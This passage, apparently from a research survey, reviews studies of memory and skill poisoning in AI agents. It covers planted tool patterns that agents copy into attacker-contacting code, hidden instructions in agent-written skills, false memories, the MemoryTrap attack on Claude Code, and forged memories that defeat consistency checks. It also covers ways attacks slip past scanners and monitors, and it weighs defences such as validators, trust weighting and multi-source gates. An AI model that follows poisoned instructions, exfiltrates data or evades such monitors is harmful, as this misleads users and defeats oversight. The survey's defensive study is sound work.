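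Wu and colleagues planted eight such tools among 232 harmless ones and gave six models 153 software tasks. The agents copied the planted pattern into a new tool in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, depending on the model. When the researchers ran the copies in a sealed environment, nearly all contacted a test server that stood in for the attacker's. The planted tools presented the harmful code as a compulsory part of the program. When they didn't, DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the code in 11.1% of tasks instead of 41.8%.

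The set-up favoured the attack, because the agents had to write a tool for every task instead of calling an existing one. The researchers also chose tasks that resembled the planted tools. On the full set of 500 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate fell from 41.8% to 25.8%.

The paper's highest figure, 86.7%, comes from 13 of 15 tasks in one narrow family, and the planted tools had descriptions matching that family. The same model scored 46.7% when the library held versions of those tools without the harmful code or its wrapping. The measure therefore seems to count some harmless imitation as poisoning, at least in these smaller tests.

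The copies were hard to detect. A list of the names of all the planted tools matched none of 275 copies. A standard code scanner flagged 85% of them, but only 7% after a one-line change to how the harmful code contacts its server. A classifier for hidden instructions caught 11% of the copies and wrongly flagged 43% of the clean tools the agents had written.

Wu and colleagues then removed the planted tools after the first round and let the library evolve for five more, replacing half of its entries each time. Three of the six models stayed infected, and Qwen3-Coder-Next was still copying the pattern in 68% of tasks in the last round. The researchers describe the spread with a formula from the study of epidemics:

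$$\rho = c \cdot q \cdot \phi$$

Here $\rho$ is the average number of new infected tools that one infected tool produces per round. $q$ is how often agents retrieve the tool in a round, $c$ is the chance that an agent copies the harmful pattern after retrieving it, and $\phi$ is the share of new tools that remain in the library. The infection should die out if $\rho$ is below 1 and may keep going if it is above 1.

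The formula explains why a model that copies readily can still lose the infection. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote tools so specific to one task that later tasks rarely retrieved them, while Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote general helpers that later tasks kept retrieving. But the formula doesn't forecast reliably. It predicted that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's infection would persist, but the infection collapsed once the planted tools were gone.

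Four lines added to the system prompt told the agent not to copy text presented as compulsory, and they cut the rate to at most 6.7% in every test. They still worked when Wu and colleagues reworded the wrapping or hid the code elsewhere in the tool. This is encouraging, but the same team designed both the defence and the attacks.

For stronger protection, Wu and colleagues propose quarantining new tools written by agents in a separate store, where no other task can retrieve them until a curator has approved and signed them. They prove that this stops the spread if nobody can forge the signature and the curator doesn't approve an infected tool. But it also prevents agents from learning from one another's new tools until someone has reviewed them.

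### Checks between writing a skill and using it

A curator could be a program. Zhang and colleagues tested an independent validator against SYNCHAIN, their attack that trains a model to hide harmful instructions in the skills it writes. Each new skill first goes to a holding area where it can't run. The validator compares the skill's files, abilities and behaviour with what the original task called for. If the skill passes, the validator signs it with a key the agent can't reach. The agent program refuses any skill that lacks this signature or has changed since signing.

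The test used Claude Code and a two-step attack, in which the agent writes a skill during one task and leaks private settings in the next. The validator cut the attack's success rate from 86.7% (26 of 30 attempts) to 16.7% (5 of 30). Under the same conditions, the rate was 83.3% with an existing tool that inspects skills before installation and 70.0% with a second model that reviewed the agent's answers. Comparing the skill with the task seems to have made the difference.

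Zhang and colleagues call the result preliminary because it covers one agent program and one kind of harm. They also warn that a harmful skill could pass the validator if its behaviour stays within what the task allows. They don't report how many harmless skills the validator rejected. The attack came from a corrupted model working on harmless tasks. If the problem is poisoned experience instead, the validator would need a task description that the attacker didn't write.

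Rewriting also weakened the SYNCHAIN attack. Without any defence, the attack on private settings succeeded about 99% of the time when it needed one task, 83% with two, 36% with three and 1% with five. At each extra step, the hidden instruction could be lost in the agent's summaries or because of its limited context. Repeated summarising may therefore remove some planted behaviour, although the claims in Dabirsiaghi's experiment, which looked like the user's wishes, survived it.

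Ying and colleagues tested two checks on SkillX, separately and together. With only an AI review of each new skill, one attack succeeded in 15 tasks. With only a monitor that blocks risky actions while the agent works, none succeeded, but with both checks, two did. The researchers suggest that the review removed some skills, the system chose others in their place, and the resulting actions didn't match the monitor's list of risky patterns.

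That could well happen, but two failures in 15 tasks are weak evidence for it. If the monitor worked equally well with and without the review, both failures would fall in the same group almost half the time. On Anything2Skill, adding the review to the monitor cut successful attacks from four to one in 20 tasks. The monitor's first list of 16 patterns had let 17 attacks through, and the researchers expanded it to 54 patterns after seeing which attacks it missed. An attacker who changed the wording again might get past the longer list too.

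### False memories with nothing suspicious in them

All of these checks look for something wrong with the text or the action, so they may miss a plain false statement. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted such statements in Aegis, a memory system for agents that Karunanidhi's company develops. In one example, the user has 20 Spotify playlists, but the false memory gives the number as 15.

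The experiment used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that tests whether an assistant can remember facts from earlier conversations. For each question, Karunanidhi added three false memories phrased to resemble it. The assistant's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The 360 false memories made up only about 1.2% of the store, but three of the 15 memories the system retrieved for each question were false.

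Aegis screens every memory before storing it. With its AI classifier on, the filter caught 83% of the hidden instructions in one test set and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. It rejected none of the 360 false memories. A better filter of the same kind probably wouldn't help much, because it would need the user's actual number of playlists, which is the information the memory is meant to supply.

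Aegis also ranks memories by provenance. Each memory's score adds its similarity to the question, multiplied by a weight $w_s$, to a trust value, multiplied by a weight $w_t$. The user's own conversations have a trust value of 0.7 and untrusted material has 0. If the other parts of the score are equal, an untrusted memory outranks a trusted one when its advantage in similarity is greater than

$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

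With the default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this margin is 0.175. The false memories had a larger similarity advantage, 0.32, so the ranking made almost no difference. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the margin to 0.544.

| What the store contained | Accuracy without ranking by provenance | Accuracy with the default weights | Accuracy with the raised trust weight |
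|---|---|---|---|
| False memories, all marked untrusted | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False memories plus many harmless untrusted ones | 31.7% | not tested | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the true answers marked untrusted | 85.8% | not tested | 4.2% |

The 70.0% is inflated because the harmless untrusted memories never contained an answer, so excluding them lost nothing useful and also removed distractions. In the last row, the raised weight pushed every useful memory out of the results. The assistant mostly admitted that it didn't know, which is better than a confident false answer but still makes the memory nearly useless. Biba's integrity rules involve the same trade-off between safety and usefulness.

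Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work, because a penalty large enough to stop false memories also excludes true ones from the same channel. This is plausible, but the experiments tried only two settings, and a margin just above 0.32 would have been worth testing. The proposed alternative is a quota that limits how many untrusted memories the assistant reads and reserves some places for them. Nobody has tested it in Aegis yet, and it would also need labels that survive laundering.

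### Cases in real products

Cisco found a way to take over the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which keeps notes about the user's projects in files. The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt, which gave them the same authority as the agent's basic instructions. In the attack, a user asks the agent to set up an unfamiliar project and approves installing a software package. The package then runs code that overwrites the notes for every project. When Cisco's researchers asked the altered agent where to store a secret key, it recommended putting the key in the project's source code and gave no warning.

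The researchers named the method MemoryTrap. Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 of Claude Code by removing user memories from the system prompt. According to Cisco, Anthropic also holds that the agent should fully trust whoever controls the user's account on the machine, including programs running under it, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This position is partly reasonable, since an attacker who can run code on the machine can already do great harm. But the altered memory files would have made the harm last by shaping the agent's advice in later sessions.

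In MemoryTrap, the package's code, not the agent, wrote the poisoned notes, so an origin check might have stopped the attack. The case still shows how much authority a product can give to its stored notes.

In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler uses the term "trust laundering" for mixing untrusted data with trusted data until the mixture passes as normal reasoning. Habler recommends tracking the provenance of every memory and being ready to quarantine bad ones quickly. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* asks how many other agents still trust their memories and summaries by default. Dabirsiaghi's tests partly answer this for summaries, since five of the nine coding agents could mistake outside text for the user's words.

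The attempts that Microsoft (2026) reported in February are closer to cases where the agent writes the poison itself. Over 60 days, its security researchers found 50 different prompts from 31 companies meant to plant advertising in AI assistants' memories. The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a ready-made request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the attempt worked, the assistant wrote the endorsement into its own memory.

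Labels that record only the channel a message came through might not catch this, because the request arrives in the box where the user normally types and would be marked as the user's own. Microsoft found the links in e-mail traffic but didn't measure how many changed an assistant's memory. It reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some methods had stopped working.

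Every company Microsoft identified was a real business, and none appeared to be a hacker or scammer. Clear public evidence that criminals already poison agents' memories is hard to find. In November, O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, described memory poisoning as a technique researchers are warning about. One of those warnings came from the security company Forcepoint, which found that a web page could plant a fake supplier or support contact that an agent would repeat as fact months later, according to IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?*.

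The laboratory results may also overstate how well such attacks work in practice. According to a January 2026 paper cited in TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, one well-known memory attack succeeded more than 70% of the time, but under idealised conditions.

Attackers publish malicious skills directly. Wu and colleagues cite an audit of 98,380 skills in online marketplaces that found 157 deliberately malicious ones. Publishing a malicious skill and waiting for someone to install it is simpler than steering what an agent learns, so criminals may have had little reason to try steering yet.

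## Tests of gates that require several independent sources

A promotion gate decides whether a candidate lesson may become a lasting instruction. Several gates look for agreement but differ in whose agreement counts. A diversity gate counts ordinary contributors, whom the system has no particular reason to trust, whereas Louck's monitor counts only authorities its owner already trusts. Good results with one design are poor evidence for the other, because a stranger can become a contributor by signing up but has to break into something to send a false confirmation in a trusted authority's name.

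### The pilot diversity gate

After showing that three planted records among 30 could get an instruction into SkillClaw's spreadsheet skill, Chen and colleagues tried a gate against the attack. It applies four rules to the sessions behind a candidate lesson:

1. They must come from at least three users.
2. They must come from at least three clusters, which are groups of accounts or records that appear to have a common origin.
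3. No one party may supply most of them.
4. Heavy overlap in their wording counts against the lesson.

The researchers gave the gate 25 poisoned candidates, each of which told agents to send data out and had support from a single cluster. All 25 had reached the skill without the gate, and none did with it. The gate accepted one control, a clean lesson with five sessions from varied contributors.

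The attack succeeded in none of 25 attempts, but the usual 95% interval for its true success rate still reaches about 13%. Sampling error matters little here, though, because a candidate from one cluster can never satisfy a rule that requires three. The trials confirm that the gate applies its rule, but they provide no evidence about an attacker whose records fall into three apparent clusters. Chen and colleagues warn that coordinated Sybil identities may achieve this.

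The single control is even weaker evidence about how many true lessons the gate would refuse, because a gate that refused nine in ten would still accept a single control 10% of the time.

The test also assumed that the candidates were already grouped. A working system would have to decide which of the 30 sessions support the same lesson before it could apply a three-user rule. If two honest users describe one fix in different words, the system might count each as the only supporter of a separate lesson. SkillClaw would also have to start recording which user each session came from.

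*Trust Without Trusting* (2026), a protocol for software agents that must decide what to rely on, combines similar conditions. It requires a minimum number of parties that have passed a check against false identities, spread over a minimum number of independent clusters, and it caps the weight of any one party or cluster. All the conditions must hold at once, because an attacker can meet any single count by creating more identities. The protocol also imposes a waiting period during which anyone may object. Such a delay would give SkillClaw's maintainers time to read a new skill, but it would end the overnight updates the system was built to provide.

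### The cost to rare true lessons

A diversity gate refuses true lessons that too few people have run into. The following figures are an illustration and don't come from any experiment. Suppose 27 honest users contribute sessions, and each has an independent 5% chance of meeting a particular fault and finding the fix. The chance that at least three of them do so is

$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{2}\binom{27}{j}(0.05)^j(0.95)^{27-j}\approx 0.15$$

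The gate would therefore refuse this correct lesson about 85% of the time. The same calculation for other lessons and thresholds gives:

| Each user's chance of meeting the lesson | At least one user meets it | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 39% | 15% |
| 10% | 94% | 77% | 52% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 98% | 93% |

Small communities would lose the most. SkillClaw's published trial had eight simulated users. In a group that size, if each user had a 5% chance of meeting a lesson, at least three users would meet it less than 1% of the time. The group would need about 85 users to raise that chance to 80%.

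These figures assume that the gate discards earlier support at the start of each learning cycle. A gate that kept a record of earlier support would eventually accept the lesson, though users would keep running into the fault in the meantime. The figures also assume that users run into the fault separately. If a software update broke everyone's spreadsheets in the same week, the lesson would pass the gate at once.

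The lost lessons would be the ones users have most reason to share. An agent can often find a common fix on its own, but a fix that one user in twenty needs is hard to find without a shared library. Meanwhile, an attacker with three convincing accounts could supply three matching records on the first night.

### A benchmark of rules for shared memory

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback for factual claims in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. In their benchmark, teams of six agents use a shared store for six rounds. The researchers wrote the scenarios, so they know which claims are true and which sources copy one another. In each round, the agents read their sources and the store, then propose claims, and an admission rule decides which claims enter the store. At the end, another agent answers a question using only the store.

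The tests covered 100 configurations with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. The independence rule resembles a diversity gate. It merges sources with nearly identical wording into groups and accepts a claim only if at least two groups support it. The majority rule accepts a claim when a cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it. The source-type rule accepts a claim when it has recent, uncontradicted support from a source labelled as authoritative, such as an official register.

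| Rule | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 11% to 100% | 10% to 96% |
| Independence | 12% to 31% | 5% to 13% |
| Source type | 12% to 16% | 13% to 48% |

The ranges cover the four models, and with each one the independence rule accepted a larger share of the false claims than of the true ones. The rule refused many true claims because they had only one original source, and it often accepted false claims when a second source had reworded the first. The percentages depend on how many scenarios of each kind the researchers wrote, and a library whose true lessons usually had several sources would lose fewer of them. Still, the experiment is the best evidence so far that a rule requiring two sources can discard most true claims.

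The researchers also tried an ideal version of the rule, which used their own record of who had copied whom. In small tests with two models, it refused every copied claim, true or false. When a claim had two independent sources, the rule accepted 95% of the false ones and 90% of the true ones. The false claims passed because their sources, though wrong, were independent.

When the store had accepted one false claim and held no competing true claim, the answering agent repeated the false claim 97% to 99% of the time, whichever model it used. In 160 cases where the store also held a true claim, the agent gave only the false answer in 15% and both answers in 29%. A store might therefore do less harm if it kept contrary evidence next to the claims it had accepted, though Li and colleagues saw this protection weaken as false claims accumulated.

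The source-type rule did best of the rules in the table, with the answering agent right 58% to 65% of the time, compared with 13% to 17% under the independence rule. But the source-type rule relies entirely on the source label. When the researchers marked a reworded false claim as coming from a register, the answering agent adopted it in 70% of cases.

### Agreement between memories

A-MemGuard defends an agent's memory by checking whether stored memories agree. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), it works out the line of reasoning that each memory retrieved for a task would lead to, removes memories whose reasoning departs from the rest, and stores the failures as lessons for later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that it stopped more than 95% of attacks while slowing the system by about 15%.

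Later tests were much less favourable. Li and colleagues adapted the consistency check into an admission rule that compared each new claim with its cited sources and the nearest claims in the store. It rejected 18% of the false claims with Llama and 1% or fewer with the other three models. With Claude Opus 5 it held back about half of all claims, but none of the false ones. A false claim that comes with a supporting source is consistent with its evidence, so the check has no inconsistency to detect.

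Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, attacked the idea of consensus directly. Their attacker can write to the agent's memory and adds forged records of past decisions that agree with one another. Once consistent forgeries make up the majority, a forged record is no longer the odd one out. The researchers ran 50 trials in each setting:

| Agent | No defence | A-MemGuard |
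|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 100% | 100% |
| Question answering | 52% | 46% |
| Online shopping | 48% | 38% |

Each figure is the share of trials in which the attack succeeded. The small reductions in the last two rows could be chance. The agents in those rows could also see other evidence when deciding, such as retrieved passages or product listings, which probably explains why the attack succeeded less often against them even without a defence. The medical agent had only its memory. All three models in the medical test are old by current standards, and the attacker could write directly into memory, which is more power than an ordinary SkillClaw user has.

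A consensus check has a different problem when it has too few records to compare. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on how agents form memories, includes an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips the check when there is only one record, since one record cannot form a consensus. When there are more records, the number of honest supporters matters. According to *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026), the amount of honest support for each claim predicts when false identities will overwhelm a rule based on agreement. True lessons that few sources support are therefore the hardest to promote and the easiest to outvote.

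### Endorsements of an exact text

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) counts user confirmations rather than recurring experience. One agent adds an entry to a shared memory, and later users who retrieve it must confirm its exact text before their agents may use it with a particular tool. The system logs each confirmation as an endorsement, and each identity can endorse an entry once. When an entry has $N$ endorsements for a tool, it becomes "community-confirmed", and others can use it with that tool without checking it themselves.

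Requiring several endorsements of the same text avoids the grouping problem in Chen and colleagues' pilot. It also suits rare lessons better, since one person can discover the fix and the others only have to judge it. But an entry that few people need will wait a long time for its endorsements. Reviewers who have never encountered the fault may also approve a plausible fix without any evidence that it works.

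If a user rejects an entry, the system freezes its promotion, flags it and refers it to a panel made up of the next users who ask for it. In the tests the panel had 31 members, of whom 20 had to accept the entry to clear it and 12 had to reject it to remove it. Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that one attempt to promote a poisoned entry succeeds:

$$\Pr[\text{promotion}] \le (1-q_{\text{pre}})^{N-f} + \sum_{h=m-f_s}^{k-f_s}\binom{k-f_s}{h}(1-q_{\text{pan}})^{h}\,q_{\text{pan}}^{\,k-f_s-h}$$

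The attacker has $f$ identities, of which $f_s$ can sit on a panel. The panel has $k$ members and clears an entry if $m$ of them accept it. An honest reviewer catches the poison with probability at least $q_{\text{pre}}$ in an ordinary confirmation and at least $q_{\text{pan}}$ on a panel.

The first term is the chance that all the honest reviewers needed to complete the count miss the poison. For example, if the gate requires ten endorsements, the attacker has three identities and each honest reviewer misses the poison half the time, this term is $0.5^7$, or about 0.8%. If the attacker has ten identities, the exponent is zero, so the term is 1 and the guarantee disappears. The proof therefore needs a cap on the attacker's identities, which some other part of the system has to enforce.

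The sum is the chance that a panel wrongly clears a disputed entry. It doesn't contain $N$, so beyond some point raising the endorsement threshold adds almost no safety, and only better reviewers help. In the simulated community of 120 users, raising the threshold from 3 to 14 lowered the limit by a factor of 58 and added an average of 0.64 approvals per user. The risk was higher when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes.

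Jiang and colleagues also ran the system with live agents, which built up shared knowledge about telecom customer-service tasks. Communities had between 12 and 90 agents, and an entry needed ten endorsements to become community-confirmed. The researchers submitted 12 poisoned entries and none was confirmed, but the 95% interval for the confirmation rate reaches about 24%. All the agents in each community, including the reviewers, came from one model family, so they may well have shared the blind spots that the simulation showed to be a danger. The researchers also leave open how well the gate would work against an attacker who kept rewording an entry until the reviewers accepted it.

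In communities of 90 agents, the shared knowledge raised the average score on new tasks from 0.65 to 0.80 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.79 to 0.89 with Kimi K2.5. It made little difference with GLM-5, which already scored 0.96 without help. Larger communities ended with more entries, with 45 to 64 in communities of 90 agents and 3 to 7 in communities of 12.

### Counting trusted authorities

Louck also varied the number of trusted authorities that must vouch for a value, normally two, from one to four, and varied the number of available vouchers over the same range. An action went through without user approval exactly when the available vouchers reached the threshold, as the rule dictates. All 18 attacks failed, even at a threshold of one, because the attackers had no trusted vouchers.

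Another test was more demanding, because the attacker had taken over some of the authorities and could make them vouch for a false value:

| Authorities under the attacker's control | Vouchers required | Attack succeeds with a plain count | Attack succeeds with a domain-aware count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two independent ones | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two in the same domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
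| Two independent ones | 3 | 0% | 0% |

A domain is the organisation or system that stands behind an authority. Louck treats two authorities as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no shared source of data. Two services run by the same vendor would fail this test, and the domain-aware monitor counts them as one voucher. The plain count treats them as two, so a single break-in at the vendor can defeat it.

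The 67% probably reflects how often the models proposed the attacker's action, since the gate did not block it once the attacker held enough vouchers. Raising the threshold to three vouchers restored the protection, but legitimate actions with only two would then have to wait for the user. Louck recommends two vouchers for routine actions that can be undone, and more for large payments or changes to passwords and permissions.

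In this design, the origin labels stop attacks, and the count of vouchers only lets some legitimate outside information back in. When Louck removed the labels, attacks succeeded as often as they did with no defence. Without the vouchers, the agents completed fewer tasks, but attacks still failed. A diversity gate relies on the count both to block attacks and to let legitimate information through, so a counting mistake does much more harm there.

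Most skills also have no obvious authority to check them against. A supplier's account number can be checked in a register and with a bank, but no official register lists correct advice about spreadsheets. The software's documentation might confirm some lessons, and a test run by the maintainers might confirm others, but neither covers many of the practical tricks that make skills valuable.

### Scoring risk and reputation instead

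Some gates score risk instead of requiring several sources. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) protects teams of agents that have private memories and a shared one. Fixed rules combine eight warning signs into a risk score between 0 and 1. The item's source and its route between agents make up 44% of the weight, and other signs include claims in the text about its own reliability. The gate blocks promotion from private to shared memory at a score of 0.34 or higher, but an agent may still read an item from memory at any score below 0.48. Further conditions block items that have low trust or come from outside sources.

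The promotion score does not depend on the number of supporters. Repetition affects only the score at reading. If more than half of the retrieved memories that contain an answer give the same one, each of those memories receives a little extra risk. This is almost the reverse of a diversity gate, which requires support from several independent sources.

Xiong and colleagues tested the defence on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about earlier conversations, removing one of its four gates at a time. With all four gates, the team of agents completed 73.6% of tasks. Without the promotion gate, it completed 60.0%, and the share of honest agents' final answers that drew on poisoned memory and failed rose from 0.9% to 14.5%. Removing any of the other gates, which check writing, reading and reuse by other agents, did less damage. Promotion seems to be a good place for a check, whatever the check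 consists of.

When there was no attack, the guard lowered task success by at most 1.5 percentage points and raised it by as much as 7.0 across ten combinations of benchmark and model. But it also learned from whether each task had succeeded, which the benchmark supplied from its answer key. In a test on other tasks, success fell from 88.4% to 67.7% when the researchers removed that feedback, and few real deployments have an answer key. The attackers also generally didn't know about the guard. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might forge the records of origin or word an item to stay below the limits.

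Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, scores the agents that write to a shared memory. Good behaviour raises an agent's trust score and bad behaviour lowers it, according to the rule

$$t_{i+1} = t_i + \frac{\delta}{1+0.01\,n}$$

where $t_i$ is the current score and $n$ is the number of signals recorded so far. The value of $\delta$ depends on the signal, for example +0.01 for a consistent write and −0.02 for one that contradicts existing memories. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete anything.

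Bhardwaj simulated groups of ten agents that each performed 200 operations. Honest agents ended with a score of about 0.945, and an agent that planted false content throughout ended at 0.048. A "sleeper" that behaved well for 100 operations before turning hostile fell from 0.902 to 0.249, just below the limit. The scores clearly separate honest agents from hostile ones, but the simulation assumes that the system notices bad writes. A false memory that contradicts nothing in the store, such as a wrong answer to a question no one has asked before, would produce no negative signal.

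Louck names SuperLocalMemory as the model for the benchmark's content-scoring rule, but that rule scores the memories themselves, whereas Bhardwaj's system scores the behaviour of agents. The rule's poor results against laundering are therefore very little evidence of how well SuperLocalMemory would resist it.

Under the published formula, the score falls slowly, which is a more basic weakness. A new agent starts at 1.0 and would have to make about 40 contradictory writes before its score dropped below 0.3. An agent that had first built up 100 good signals would have to make more than 80, assuming that a score can't rise above 1. Bhardwaj's simulation used a different version of the scoring, which starts agents at 0.667, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Even so, such a gate could let an agent plant many times the three records that were enough to poison SkillClaw's spreadsheet skill.

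## Why agreement does not show that sources are independent

A diversity gate needs support from separate observations, but it counts contributors, and several contributors can rely on the same observation. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives an example in which three analysts predict that a company will default on its debts. One has examined the audited accounts, another has payment data from the company's banks, and a third has interviewed its main suppliers. Suppose instead that the three analysts write different, detailed arguments that all rely on one credit-rating report. A reader sees three matching predictions in both cases, but in the second case, if the credit report is wrong, all three predictions will probably be wrong too.

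An evidence root is the original observation that one or more reports come from. The analysts with separate information have three evidence roots between them, and the analysts who read the credit report have one.

A shared source can defeat a gate that counts users, even when nobody holds false accounts. Suppose the agents of three honest SkillClaw users open the same web page and follow a harmful spreadsheet tip on it. Their sessions satisfy a three-user rule, although the tip came from one page. The pilot gate that Chen, Jiang and colleagues tried also requires three clusters, so it might refuse the lesson if the system recognised the page as a common origin.

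### Identical reports that warrant different beliefs

Let $\Theta$ be the unknown fact, such as whether the company will default, and let $R$ be the reports a system already has. Bara defines a new report $Z$ as adding nothing when

$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0$$

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much $Z$ would reduce uncertainty about $\Theta$ for someone who already has $R$. Bara calls such a report an epistemic Sybil extension, because it inflates apparent support as fake (Sybil) identities inflate the apparent number of people. The definition doesn't depend on wording or motive, so an honest colleague who rewrites the credit report adds as little information as a fraudster who copies it. Bara also applies a standard result from information theory, that reports made only from one source can't together contain more information about the fact than the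 source does.

A system that sees only the reports often can't tell whether the definition applies. Suppose a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and a report on it is right 70% of the time. After one positive report, the claim has a probability of 0.70. A second positive report then arrives. If it is a copy of the first, the probability should stay at 0.70. If it comes from an independent source with the same accuracy, the probability should rise to

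$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2} = \frac{0.49}{0.58} \approx 0.845$$

The two reports look the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both. That answer will be wrong by at least 0.072 in one case. Bara proves this for any accuracy between 0.5 and 1, and shows that choosing the answer at random doesn't lower the average error.

The theorem allows a sensible compromise when the system knows how common copying is. If half of all such pairs were copies, for example, the best probability after two positive reports would be about 0.75. That estimate might work well among honest contributors, but an attacker can make copies much more common than they were in the past, so it would be wrong during an attack, when the system needs it.

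### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara tested the effect with more than 20,000 calls to one small language model. The model read short memos about fictional companies, so it couldn't have learned the answers in training. Each memo gave the revenue of one part of the business outright, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over an earlier quarter. The model had to work out the total. The figures in the memos differed from the companies' true revenue by a random amount, so even a model that read them perfectly would make errors.

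Bara combined the model's estimates into a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one reading of one memo, the interval contained the true revenue in 94.0% of 300 cases. When 32 readings of the same memo were combined as if they were independent, that fell to 26.3%. The extra readings made the interval much narrower without making the estimate much more accurate.

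Bara then held the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. The interval contained the truth 40.0% of the time when all 16 reports came from one memo, and 92.7% of the time when each report had its own memo. The reports were combined the same way in both cases, so the shared memo caused the overconfidence, not the number of reports alone.

A method that took account of shared memos did much better, with coverage between 85.0% and 94.0% for any number of readings. It was still somewhat overconfident because it assumed that each reading would contain new mistakes, when in fact the model often repeated earlier ones. Averaging 32 readings cut the variance of the error by 18%, while the assumption implied 65%. Bara used 100 other companies to estimate the correlation between the mistakes at 0.719. Including this correlation brought coverage back to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara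 tried this correction after seeing the simpler method fail, so the result is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons.

### What ten reports are worth

It would be too strict to treat every report from one source as a single report, because a second reader may catch something that the first missed. Bara's model divides the error in a report into an error in the source, which all readers inherit, and an error in the reading. The number of independent reports that $m$ reports from one source are worth is then

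$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two reports. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, for instance when they interview several people from one neighbourhood.

If readers' mistakes are independent, $\rho$ is just the source's share of the total error variance. Bara's estimates were about 2,519 for the source and 5,108 for the reading, which gives a $\rho$ of 0.33. If the readers' mistakes are also correlated, the shared part grows:

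$$\rho = \frac{2519 + 0.719 \times 5108}{2519 + 5108} \approx 0.81$$

| Reports from one source | Worth, if reading errors are independent ($\rho = 0.33$) | Worth, if they are correlated as measured ($\rho \approx 0.81$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Any number | at most 3.0 | at most 1.2 |

Ten readings by the same model are therefore worth only slightly more than one. A better model wouldn't make the extra readings much more useful. If it read the memo perfectly, the first reading would extract everything and the rest would add nothing.

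The formula is exact only if errors follow a normal distribution and every pair of reports is equally correlated. The model in Bara's test made more large errors than a normal distribution predicts. The estimates also come from arithmetic on invented memos, so we can't assume the figure of 0.81 applies to a gate for skills. The formula also assumes that whoever wrote the source was honestly trying to measure something. An attacker's page may contain no information about whether a tip works, however many agents read it.

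Bara's experiment concerns reports that share a known memo, but a record of origins can't rule out every hidden connection. Two documents by different authors may both rely on a rumour that neither cites. Bara points out that contributors who gain influence by appearing independent have a reason to hide what they share, and that nobody has yet designed a scheme that always makes it best for them to report origins honestly. Until someone does, engineers could borrow from methods for combining sensor readings whose correlation is unknown. These methods give up some precision so that the combined estimate isn't overconfident, whatever the correlation.

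### Jurors who hear the same evidence

In the 18th century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each juror is more likely than not to be right, and the jurors judge independently, the chance that a majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. A very large jury would then be almost infallible, which seems hard to believe. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, trace the problem to the assumption of independence. Jurors hear the same witnesses and see the same exhibits instead of each investigating the crime separately, so if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, the hair may mislead all of them.

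In their model, the truth influences the evidence, and the evidence influences the votes. Adding jurors helps the majority reach the best interpretation of the evidence, but it can't correct misleading evidence. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict therefore approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

Suppose a defendant has an even chance of being guilty before the trial, the evidence points to the truth 90% of the time, and each juror interprets it correctly 70% of the time. If twelve jurors vote to convict, guilt is more than 99.99% likely in Condorcet's model, which treats each juror as independently right 70% of the time. In Dietrich and List's model, where all the jurors rely on the same evidence, the probability is about 90%, and a larger jury can't raise it above 90%. If a court required 95% certainty, a unanimous jury of any size could not justify a conviction.

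Agents that judge the same trajectories are in the same position as the jurors. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) proposes that separate models write an agent's lessons and that reviewers unanimously approve each one before the system stores it. This is meant to avoid what the paper calls the Self-Confirmation Trap, in which an agent stores a lesson that excuses its own mistake. In the paper's example, a task forbids paying for a reservation change with travel certificates. The agent tries this, the payment fails, and the agent concludes that it should have taken the steps in a different order. A separate reviewer who checks the rules could catch that mistake. Unanimity would help much less against an attacker's convincing record, which could mislead every reviewer.

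### When one source can be better than two

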